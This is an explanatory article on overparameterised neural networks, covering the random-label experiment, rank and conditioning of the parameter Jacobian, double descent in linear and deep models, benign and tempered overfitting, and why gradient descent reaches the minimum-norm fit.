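# Overparameterisation, interpolation and the well-conditioning hypothesis for large neural networks

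## What are overparameterisation, interpolation and the parameter Jacobian?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from examples. A network is overparameterised when its parameters outnumber the conditions that the training examples impose. Such a network can often reproduce every training label exactly, which is called interpolation. Large networks often fit their training data exactly, or very nearly, and still predict well, although statisticians used to expect poor predictions from a model that reproduces the noise in real data. Theories of how training achieves the fit rely heavily on the parameter Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each training output changes with each parameter.

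### Training as a system of equations

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the list of p parameters. The dataset holds n inputs with their labels. If the network produces k numbers for each input, matching all the labels means solving N = nk equations in p unknowns.

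For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has n = 50,000 training images. A classifier gives each image one score per class, so k = 10 and N = 500,000. A simple network for this task has one hidden layer of 512 units. If each image is 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers, the network needs 2,352 × 512 weights into the hidden layer, 512 × 10 weights out of it and 522 constant offsets. The total is p = 1,209,866, or about 2.4 parameters per equation. A layer's width is its number of units, and theorists usually raise p by widening the layers while holding the data fixed.

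Many authors compare p with n rather than N. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the heavily overparameterised regime as the one where parameters far outnumber training samples. The two counts are equal when each example has one output, but with ten outputs p/n overstates the overparameterisation tenfold, because N is the count that matters for solving the equations.

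The objective, or loss, measures how far the network is from a fit. Squared loss adds up the squared differences between outputs and labels, L(θ) = ½ Σ (output − label)², and is zero exactly when the network interpolates. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient of the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the step size η is called the learning rate. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They also tend to train classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low probability on the correct class. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points out that zero cross-entropy would need infinite outputs, so a network trained on it can approach zero loss but never reach it. Much of the theory assumes squared loss for this reason.

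Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training, and it estimates the error on new data from the same source. A network generalises well when its test error is low.

### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory ties the difference between training and test error to the model's capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Belkin gives a typical bound, in which the difference is at most of the order of √(capacity/n), where n is the number of training examples. When capacity is small compared with n, a low training error is good evidence of a low test error. When the model can fit any labelling of the examples, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, since no error rate can be higher than 1. This doesn't imply that the test error will be high, but working statisticians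 drew that conclusion, and a textbook that Belkin quotes warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this expectation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a class drawn at random and trained standard image networks on the result, without retuning anything. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Inception and AlexNet were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image; the others were fully connected. The table gives results without the usual safeguards against overfitting, namely randomly cropped copies of the images and a penalty on large parameters.

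| Network | p | p/N | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 3.3 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 2.8 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 3.5 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 2.4 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

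The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on both the true labels and the random ones, with the same size and optimiser. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on true labels and 10%, which is chance for ten classes, after training on random labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them while learning from the correct ones, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew.

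On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. By the count of equations it was not overparameterised, since N is about 1.28 billion and Inception V3 has only some tens of millions of parameters. Accuracy is also a weaker condition than interpolation, because it requires only that the right class get the highest score, not that all 1,000 scores match their targets. The accuracies in the table therefore do not by themselves show overparameterisation or interpolation.

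*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the experiment rules out one defence of the classical theory, that p exaggerates capacity because gradient descent may reach only a small and simple subset of the functions the network can express. If the reachable subset were simple, training on random labels would have stalled at a high error, and it did not. The paper adds that if labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier is wrong on a fraction q of new cases, an interpolating model has zero training error but a true error of at least q. The two errors then differ by at least q no matter how much data there is, so no bound on the difference that shrinks to zero as data grows can hold for the model.

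Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and one output needs only 2n + d weights to memorise any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. For the CIFAR-10 images above, that is 102,352 weights. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that they fall at n separate points, then gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the points. Each unit responds only to points above its threshold, so the n-by-n matrix of responses is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal. The matrix is therefore invertible, and solving one linear system gives the output weights. The theorem shows that weights fitting the labels exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

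In practice, the network size needed does grow with the data. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks of many widths on nested subsets of CIFAR-10, from a sixteenth of the images to all of them. The width needed to memorise random labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images. The number of parameters in such a network grows about as the square of its width, so p had to grow roughly as n^0.8, a little more slowly than the number of equations.

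Networks can also memorise their training images when the labels are correct. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer on the true ImageNet labels and attached one extra linear layer to predict a random label for each image. Only the extra layer learned from the random labels. It predicted about 70% of them correctly by the end of training, so the network's internal description of each image had become specific enough to tell individual images apart. The same extra layer failed on a network with untrained weights. Suppressing this memorisation raised the transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but lowered the test accuracy of a convolutional network on another dataset.

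How strange all this is remains in dispute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that there was never much of a mystery, and reproduces the partly corrupted CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older method of fitting smooth functions to data. Wilson also points to bounds that charge a model for the length of its shortest description and ignore how many other functions it could have expressed. One of them caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with 95% probability. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that simplicity in an individual model depends on the chosen encoding and has no proven link to good prediction. That seems too strong against a bound which does hold once the encoding is fixed in advance and the trained network turns out to be compressible. What the bound leaves unexplained is why training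 on real photographs yields compressible networks, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks lean further that way. (Test error can even fall again as a network grows past the size at which it first interpolates, an effect known as double descent.)

### The parameter Jacobian, its rank and its conditioning

The question of whether training can reach a fit at all is more tractable, and the parameter Jacobian helps answer it. The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row for each of the N training outputs and one column for each of the p parameters. Each entry is the derivative of the row's output with respect to the column's parameter, at the current parameter setting. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the training outputs change by approximately Jδ.

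A linear model shows how J behaves, because there J is constant and the approximation is exact. For example, the model f(x; θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ with two training examples has N = 2 and p = 3, and the rows of J are the two inputs. If these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the first parameter affects only the first output, the second affects only the second output, and the third affects neither. Then θ = (0, 1, 0) fits the labels 0 and 1.

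The rank of J is the number of independent directions in which parameter changes can move the outputs. Here the rank is 2, the maximum for two outputs, so J has full row rank. For any small change in the training outputs, there is then a small parameter change that produces it. The singular values measure how strongly J acts in each direction. J maps the ball of parameter changes of length at most 1 to an ellipse of output changes, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. For this J the ellipse is a circle and both singular values are 1. The condition number, which is the largest of the N singular values divided by the smallest, is therefore also 1, the lowest possible value.

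If the two inputs are instead near-duplicates, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0), as two photographs of the same scene might be, the rows of J still point in different directions, so J still has full row rank. The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel K = JJᵀ, the N-by-N matrix of dot products between the rows of J. Here K has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001), and its eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.00005. The singular values are therefore about 1.41 and 0.007, and the condition number is about 200.

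Fitting the labels 0 and 1 now needs θ₁ = 0 and θ₁ + 0.01θ₂ = 1, so θ₂ = 100. Full rank still guarantees an exact fit, but the fit needs a parameter a hundred times larger than before. This is because two nearly identical inputs have different labels. If both labels were 1, θ = (1, 0, 0) would fit them. Random labels often give similar inputs different labels. With ten classes, two near-duplicate images get different random labels nine times in ten, whereas their true labels usually agree.

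Poor conditioning also slows training. Let r be the list of differences between outputs and labels. The gradient of the squared loss is Jᵀr, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns r into (I − ηK)r, where I is the identity matrix. The error along an axis with singular value σ is multiplied by 1 − ησ² at each step. In the near-duplicate example, the learning rate must stay below about 1, or the error along the strong axis grows. At η = 0.5, the error the two outputs share vanishes almost at once, while the error in their difference takes about 40,000 steps to fall to a little over a third of its starting size. For a real network, J changes as the parameters move, so this calculation holds only approximately and over small steps.

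Rank and conditioning are thus separate properties, but they are hard to tell apart on a computer because rounding turns exact zeros into tiny numbers. Measuring the rank of a large J therefore requires choosing a threshold, and the number of singular values above it is called the numerical rank. *Flat oceans* (2026), a study of trained networks, counts singular values larger than a billionth of the largest one and repeats the count at a millionth and at a trillionth. The near-duplicate matrix has numerical rank 2 at all three thresholds, but it would have numerical rank 1 at a threshold of one hundredth.

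If p is less than N, J cannot have full row rank, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero. If p is at least N, Belkin argues by counting parameters that K should be invertible at most parameter settings. The well-conditioning hypothesis is the stronger assumption that the smallest singular value of J stays well away from zero in heavily overparameterised networks.

The same literature also uses "Jacobian" for the input-output Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, at one input, with the parameters held fixed. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses its singular values to measure how many independent changes in an image a network responds to. In the linear model, the rows of J are the training inputs, while the input-output Jacobian is the parameter list (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃). A "low-rank Jacobian" can mean either matrix, and a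 finding about one does not carry over to the other.

J bears on whether training can fit the data, which is a separate question from whether the fit generalises. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same randomly labelled images. The networks' predictions came to agree almost perfectly on the training images but conflicted on new images, with increasing confidence. Satisfying the N equations therefore left their predictions on other images almost entirely undetermined. The labels also do not appear in J. At a given random starting point, the small Inception network has the same J, with the same rank and singular values, whether it is then trained on true labels and scores 86% on new images or on random labels and scores 10%.

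## Why can test error fall again after a model fits its data exactly?

Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its test error falls while the model picks up real patterns, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. Linear regression produces the same curve, and theorists can calculate its error exactly at every size, so most of what they know about double descent comes from linear regression.

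### How small singular values amplify noise

Suppose the labels are y = Xθ* + ε, where each row of X is one training input, θ* is the best possible parameter list and ε is noise. There is one output per example, so N = n, and X is also the parameter Jacobian J. When p exceeds n, infinitely many parameter settings fit the labels. The usual choice is the one closest to the origin, the minimum-norm solution θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Gradient descent reaches this solution if it starts from zero.

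Fitting the near-duplicate inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0) exactly can turn a small label error into a large prediction error. Let θ* = (1, 0, 0), so that both correct labels are 1, and suppose an error raises the second label to 1.1. An exact fit then needs θ₁ = 1 and 0.01θ₂ = 0.1, so θ₂ = 10. For a new input (0, 1, 0), the model predicts 10, but the correct prediction is 0. The label error of 0.1 grows to 10 because the training inputs differ by only 0.01 in the second coordinate, while the new input's second coordinate is 1.

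In a 2023 workshop paper, Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues, in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, write the general case as a sum over the singular values σᵣ of X. The noise changes the prediction at a new input x by

Σᵣ (1/σᵣ)(x · vᵣ)(uᵣ · ε),

where uᵣ is a pattern across the training outputs and vᵣ is the matching direction in parameter space. A term is large when the singular value is small, the noise has a large component along uᵣ and the new input has a large component along vᵣ.

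Small singular values are most likely when p is close to n. Take n inputs, each with p independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Each input has a squared length of about p, of which the part perpendicular to the other n − 1 inputs contributes p − n + 1 on average. With n = 100 and p = 1,000, that is 901 out of about 1,000. With n = p = 100, it is 1 out of about 100, so each input is almost a linear combination of the others, and the smallest singular value is close to zero.

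Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, get the size of the effect from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. For p greater than n, the singular values of X lie roughly between √p − √n and √p + √n. The condition number is therefore about

(√(p/n) + 1) / (√(p/n) − 1),

which is 42 at p/n = 1.1, 5.8 at 2, 3 at 4 and 1.2 at 100. At p = n the formula divides by zero. The condition number of an actual square matrix is finite there, but it grows in proportion to n. Below the threshold n and p swap roles, so the condition number has its peak at p = n. Poggio and colleagues describe this as a known fact that people seldom quote, and they found the same peak in kernel matrices, whose entries measure the similarity between pairs of random inputs.

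The test error peaks in the same place. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived it exactly for Gaussian inputs. In their model the label depends on D features, and the regression uses only p of them. For p of at least n + 2, the expected squared test error is

S(1 − n/p) + (M + V)(1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

S is the squared length of θ* on the features in use, M is its squared length on the features left out, and V is the noise variance. The features left out act exactly like extra noise.

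The minimum-norm solution always lies in the n-dimensional space that the training inputs span. For Gaussian inputs, this is a random subspace of the p-dimensional parameter space, so on average it captures a share n/p of the squared length of θ* and misses the remaining 1 − n/p. The total amplification of the noise is Σ 1/σᵣ². Its expected value is n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1, and infinite when p is n or n + 1.

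One of their examples has D = 100, n = 40, a θ* of squared length 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.04. With randomly chosen features, the error is 1.7 at p = 20 and about 26 at p = 38. Past the threshold it falls from 25 at p = 42 to 1.6 at p = 60, 0.89 at p = 80 and 0.67 at p = 100, the lowest value on the curve. Belkin and colleagues proved that using every feature is best whenever the ratio of signal to noise exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is 1.7 here; the actual ratio is 25. If someone knows which features matter and adds them in order of importance, the lowest error instead comes at some p no larger than n, as classical statistics predicts. So adding features past the threshold helps when useful features are plentiful, individually weak and hard to identify in advance.

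Real data behave in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted linear regressions to data on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes, varying the number of examples, and the test error spiked at the threshold on all three. They then disabled the causes one at a time:

- They deleted every singular value of X below a cutoff.
- They projected the test inputs onto the directions in which the training inputs vary most.
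- They replaced the labels with the predictions of the best linear model, so that a linear model could fit them with nothing left over.

Each change weakened or removed the spike. The last one also shows that the "noise" does not have to be random. Any pattern the model cannot express has the same effect, like the left-out features in Belkin and colleagues' formula.

A high condition number does not produce a peak in test error unless the model also fits the noise. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) measured random-feature models, which are linear models on top of a fixed layer of random units. The condition number always peaked at p = n, but the test error peaked only when the training loss became very small, and the settings with the worst conditioning had the weakest peaks. This is because gradient descent takes longest to fit the axes with tiny singular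 values, so if training ends early, the noise along them never enters the parameters. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large parameters, has a similar effect. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) showed that the peak disappears when the penalty is set to its best strength.

### Why good conditioning is not enough

The formula of Belkin and colleagues shows that conditioning does not explain the whole curve, because a model can predict poorly even when p is large enough to make X well conditioned. In the table, n = 100 and the model uses every feature, so M = 0. All features have equal variance, and the squared length of θ* stays fixed as p grows.

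| p | p/n | Condition number | Noise multiplier, n/(p − n − 1) | Share of signal missed, 1 − n/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.1 | 42 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 2 | 5.8 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At p = 10,000 the matrix is almost perfectly conditioned and the noise adds almost no error, but the model is nearly useless. The 100 training examples give information about only 100 of the 10,000 directions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others. The model's predictions on new inputs are therefore close to zero whatever the true values are, even though it still fits the training data exactly.

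The model needs unequal features, with a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones that absorb the noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) made this condition precise in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. They call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error still approaches the best possible value as the amount of data grows.

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, that is, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Cut the list after the first s entries. Bartlett and colleagues measure the length and flatness of the remaining tail by two effective ranks:

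r_s = (λ_{s+1} + λ_{s+2} + …) / λ_{s+1}

R_s = (λ_{s+1} + λ_{s+2} + …)² / (λ_{s+1}² + λ_{s+2}² + …)

If the tail consists of q equal variances, both ranks equal q. If one variance dominates the tail, both are close to 1.

Let s* be the smallest cut at which r_s is at least bn, where b is a constant. The tail beyond s* is then long compared with the number of examples. The theorem has these parts:

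- If s* is at least a certain constant fraction of n, the noise raises the expected test error by at least a constant fraction of the noise variance, however large n is.
- Otherwise the noise raises the test error by about V(s*/n + n/R_{s*}), up to constant factors.
- Error in recovering the signal is at most a constant times λ₁‖θ*‖² times the larger of √(r₀/n) and r₀/n, apart from a term that depends on the desired confidence.

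Overfitting is therefore benign when r₀/n, s*/n and n/R_{s*} all shrink to zero. The term s*/n is the usual error from estimating s* coefficients from n noisy examples, and n/R_{s*} is the error from using the tail to fit the rest of the noise. If all the variances are equal, r₀ equals p, which is larger than n, so r₀/n does not shrink to zero.

The shape of the spectrum can greatly change how much of the signal a model misses. With n = 1,000, p = 100,000 and equal variances, the condition number is 1.2, the noise multiplier is 0.01 and the model misses 99% of the signal. Suppose instead that five directions have a variance of 1 and carry all of the signal, while the other 99,995 each have a variance of 0.0001. The tail variances then sum to about 10, r₅ is about 100,000 and r₀ is about 15. The noise multiplier is about 5/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.015, almost as low as before, but the model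 misses only about 0.01% of the signal.

Because the tail has so many directions, any two training inputs are almost perpendicular within it. Each input therefore has a nearly private direction in which the fit can store that example's noise. A new input has hardly any component along those directions, so the stored noise barely affects its prediction. In matrix terms, the tail adds roughly 10 times the identity to XXᵀ, which acts on the five strong directions like a ridge penalty of 10 and shrinks their coefficients by about 1%.

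The tail also keeps the smallest singular value of X away from zero, but the condition number in this example is about 12, ten times as large as with equal variances. A large condition number is unavoidable because the strongest direction gives XXᵀ an eigenvalue of at least about nλ₁, while the average eigenvalue is only the sum of all the variances. The condition number of X is therefore at least about √(n/r₀), and benign overfitting requires n/r₀ to grow without limit. In linear regression, a smallest singular value well above zero accompanies good prediction, but a condition number near 1 rules it out.

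Few spectra that stay fixed as n grows pass the test. If λᵢ = 1/i², the variances beyond a cut s sum to about 1/s, so r_s is about s and reaches bn only when s is itself about bn. The number of strong directions then grows in proportion to n, and the error from noise does not shrink to zero. The spectrum λᵢ = 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) passes, because r_s is about s ln s, which reaches bn while s is still a small part of n. But the noise term shrinks only like 1/ln n, which is still 0.07 at a million examples. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for variances of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. They consider the case with five strong directions more typical, where the dimension is finite but much larger than n and the tail has a small, even variance.

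*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to interpolating solutions that minimise measures of size other than Euclidean length. It recovers the criteria of Bartlett and colleagues in the Euclidean case. For some other measures, including the sum of absolute values, benign overfitting can depend on whether the data are Gaussian, so conclusions from Gaussian examples may not hold for other data.

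### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Models that fail Bartlett and colleagues' test can fail by very different amounts. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort learning methods by their test error on noisy data as n grows without limit. Overfitting is tempered if the error settles at a finite level above the best possible error. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, for a classifier, rises to the level of random guessing.

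They applied these definitions to kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite list of features that a similarity function defines. Very wide networks in the kernel regime behave in this way. The starting point is an approximate formula from statistical physics, in which each feature direction has a learnability Lᵢ between 0 and 1. When the model interpolates, the learnabilities sum to n, and the noise contributes

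V × n / (n − ΣLᵢ²)

to the test error. If the variances fall off steeply, about n directions have a learnability near 1 and the rest have almost none. Then ΣLᵢ² is close to n and the error explodes. If the variances fall off very slowly, the learnability spreads thinly over a great many directions, ΣLᵢ² is small compared with n, and the noise adds almost nothing. With p equal variances every learnability is n/p, and the formula gives V × p/(p − n), which agrees with the exact result of Belkin and colleagues for large n.

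Mallinar and colleagues found a case between these extremes. When the variances fall as i^(−α), with α greater than 1, the test error approaches α times the noise variance. A 1/i² spectrum therefore gives tempered overfitting, with a test error of twice the noise variance. For the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernels of fully connected ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, α is 1 + 1/d, where d is the input dimension. The test error then exceeds the noise variance by a fraction 1/d, or 10% when d = 10. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations matched it closely.

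Their experiments on deep networks used image classifiers with some of the training labels flipped. The table sets the findings side by side.

| Method | Overfitting as n grows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression with a ridge penalty | Benign | Theory and simulation |
| Laplace or ReLU tangent kernel, exact fit | Tempered | Theory; simulation for the Laplace kernel |
| Gaussian kernel, exact fit | Catastrophic | Theory and simulation |
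| Deep networks trained to an exact fit | Tempered | Experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST |
| Deep networks stopped early | Close to benign | Experiments on SVHN and MNIST |

Mallinar and colleagues found that more training data did not eliminate the extra test error of networks that fit noisy labels exactly. They trained a large residual network, which has shortcut connections between its layers, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and the excess over the best possible error levelled off above zero as the training set grew. The same happened with a small network on a task where the correct answer was always 1. When they followed a single network through training, its test error came close to the best possible value early on, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. All the datasets were of moderate size, and the paper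 leaves open whether an interpolating network would be benign or catastrophic on some other task.

Proofs for networks cover narrower cases, and their results depend heavily on the input dimension, d. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) summarises a 2023 result by Kornowski and colleagues on two-layer networks that learn a constant function from n examples, some with flipped labels. Overfitting is benign when d is at least of the order of n² log n, and only tempered when d = 1. For a thousand examples, n² log n is about seven million, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025), however, shows benign overfitting without requiring d to grow with n, but in the kernel regime and with a specially designed random initialisation.

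Test error seems to depend more on how locally a method responds to each training example than on whether it interpolates. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies an old method that predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with weights that fall off as a power β of distance. The method fits every label exactly for any positive β. Overfitting is benign when β equals the dimension of the inputs, but it can be catastrophic when β is smaller, because distant training examples then have more influence on each prediction.

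### Double descent in deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration in deep networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, for 4,000 passes through the data. When 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels were deliberately wrong, the test error fell as width increased, rose to a peak near the width where the training error reached zero, then fell again. With the original labels, the peak shrank to a plateau. A peak appeared even without added noise on CIFAR-100 and in translation models. This agrees with the linear theory, in which patterns that the model cannot express act as noise.

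A simple count of parameters explains the position of the peak less well. Anything that made the training set harder to fit, such as wrong labels, randomly altered copies of the images or more examples, moved the peak to larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error, and they expect the peak where this number is close to n. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so the test error of a large network trained on noisy labels could fall, rise and fall again during training. More data could also worsen test performance by moving a model back towards the threshold. For some sizes of translation model, training on 4.5 times as many sentences gave a worse test loss. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis is informal. They had no principled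 way to set the cutoff for "almost no error" or to predict the width of the critical region.

Their explanation for the peak carries over from linear models. At the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and forcing the model to fit the last wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network has many exact fits, and training can find one that fits the noise without doing much harm to other predictions. No one has proved this for deep networks in general. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes the peak as rigorously understood in linear, random-feature and kernel models, and nonlinear deep networks as more complex. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) offers some indirect support. It measured how many effective parameters a network uses on training inputs and on new inputs separately, and found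 that past the threshold, larger networks did not necessarily compute more complex functions on the new inputs.

Some recent tests follow the same pattern. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the test error of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 peaked near the threshold and then fell steadily. The largest network had 4.15 million parameters and reached 72.0% accuracy. The paper counts this as 83-fold overparameterisation, but each image has ten outputs, so the network has 8.3 parameters per equation. On 10,000 MNIST digits, accuracy rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% at what the paper counts as 93-fold overparameterisation.

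Cheng and Spiegel (2026) come closer to isolating the cause in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The best prediction then gives each class a probability of one tenth, for a cross-entropy of ln 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had an average test loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions that were usually wrong. The researchers then averaged the predicted probabilities of many networks, sampled by a noisy version of gradient descent that also penalises large weights. The averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303 and showed no pronounced peak. The result was similar with 20% random labels.

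This suggests that most of the peak comes from relying on one arbitrary fit among those the data allow, which is the variance in the linear formula. But the sampling method also regularises each network, so the comparison changes two things at once. Averaging ordinarily trained networks is a cleaner test, and its results were mixed. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or more networks removed the rise in error between two widths near the peak. With completely random labels, an average of 16 networks still got worse.

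In diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from corrupted copies, the second descent does not bring the error back to a good level. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small photographs of faces, pairing each photograph with a fixed set of noisy copies. The test loss peaked where the model could first fit all the copies. With 100 copies of each photograph, reaching that point takes about 100 times as many parameters as with one, since every copy adds its own equations. But the test loss began to rise much earlier, when the number of parameters was comparable to the number of photographs, and after the peak it settled above its earlier minimum.

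Urfin and colleagues trace the failure to the training target. For a finite set of photographs, the function that removes noise best on average reproduces those photographs. Large models approximated this function very well, so they memorised more as they solved the training problem better. With early stopping, large models were still the best choice and beat unregularised models of every size.

Ordinary practice often hides the peak as well. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in studies of how the performance of language models and vision transformers changes with size. The paper suggests that early stopping may be one reason. This would fit the finding that random-feature models show a peak only once the training loss is very small.

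### Does older theory already explain this?

Wilson sees little mystery in double descent and traces it back to work on linear models in 1989. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. When the data lie near a simple curve, the polynomial follows that curve, because the low powers carry little penalty. When the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit the data exactly. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can express almost any function but favours simple ones among those that fit.

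The bounds based on description length make this formal. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

P is the weight that a prior, fixed before anyone has seen the data, gives to the trained model. It can be large for a model that compresses to a short file. But with 50,000 examples, zero training error and 95% confidence, this form of the bound guarantees a test error below 10% only if the model can be described in at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Related PAC-Bayes bounds average over many similar models and are less strict.

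Wilson applies the same reasoning to the second descent. Once models fit the training data exactly, making them larger no longer improves the fit, but it increases the share of parameter settings that are flat, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Flat solutions tend to compress well. As a residual network trained on CIFAR-100 was made larger, the loss curved sharply in a growing number of directions until the network reached the threshold for fitting the data exactly. Beyond that threshold, the number fell along with the test loss. PAC-Bayes bounds also tightened as networks grew during the second descent.

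Wilson is right that the phenomena are old, but the argument is weaker as an explanation of the peak. An upper bound on the error can be high where the error itself is low, so a bound that rises at the threshold does not explain why the error rises there. Compressibility also has to be measured after training, whereas the linear formula gives the peak's position and height from n, p and the sizes of the signal and the noise.

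Researchers also define "benign overfitting" differently. Wilson uses the term for any model that can fit pure noise and still predicts reasonably well on structured data. The partly corrupted CIFAR-10 experiment meets this definition, although test error rises steadily with the share of wrong labels. The stricter definition of Bartlett and colleagues requires the effect of wrong labels to disappear as the amount of data grows, which did not happen when Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to an exact fit.

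## Which of the many perfect fits does training choose?

When p exceeds N, the perfect fits form a surface in parameter space. If J has full row rank, the surface has p − N dimensions around each fit, because N equations remove N degrees of freedom. For the network with one hidden layer of 512 units in the random-label experiment, the surface would have 709,866 dimensions.

The three-parameter linear model with training inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and labels 0 and 1 shows how much the choice can matter. Every parameter setting (0, 1, c) fits both labels exactly. For the new input (0, 0, 1), the model predicts c, which can be any number. The data do not determine c, so its value depends on the training procedure.

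### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution

In a linear model the training outputs are Jθ, and each step of gradient descent on the squared loss changes θ by −ηJᵀr, where r = Jθ − y is the list of errors. The vector Jᵀr is a sum of the rows of J, each multiplied by the error on its own equation. Every update therefore lies in the row space of J, the set of all combinations of its rows. The rest follows in four steps:

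1. If θ starts at zero, it remains a combination of rows throughout training, so θ = Jᵀa for some list a of N numbers.
2. If J has full row rank and the learning rate is small enough, the errors shrink to zero, so Jθ = y in the end.
3. Putting the two together gives JJᵀa = y. Since K = JJᵀ is invertible, a = K⁻¹y and θ̂ = JᵀK⁻¹y. This is the only perfect fit in the row space.
4. Any other perfect fit equals θ̂ + v, where Jv = 0. Then v is perpendicular to every row, and so to θ̂, and the squared length of the other fit is ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖². So θ̂ is the shortest.

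If training starts at another point θ₀, the same argument applies to the difference θ − θ₀, and gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to θ₀. Gradient descent never changes the part of θ₀ that is orthogonal to the row space. In the three-parameter model, starting at (0, 0, 5) leads to (0, 1, 5), which predicts 5 for the input (0, 0, 1).

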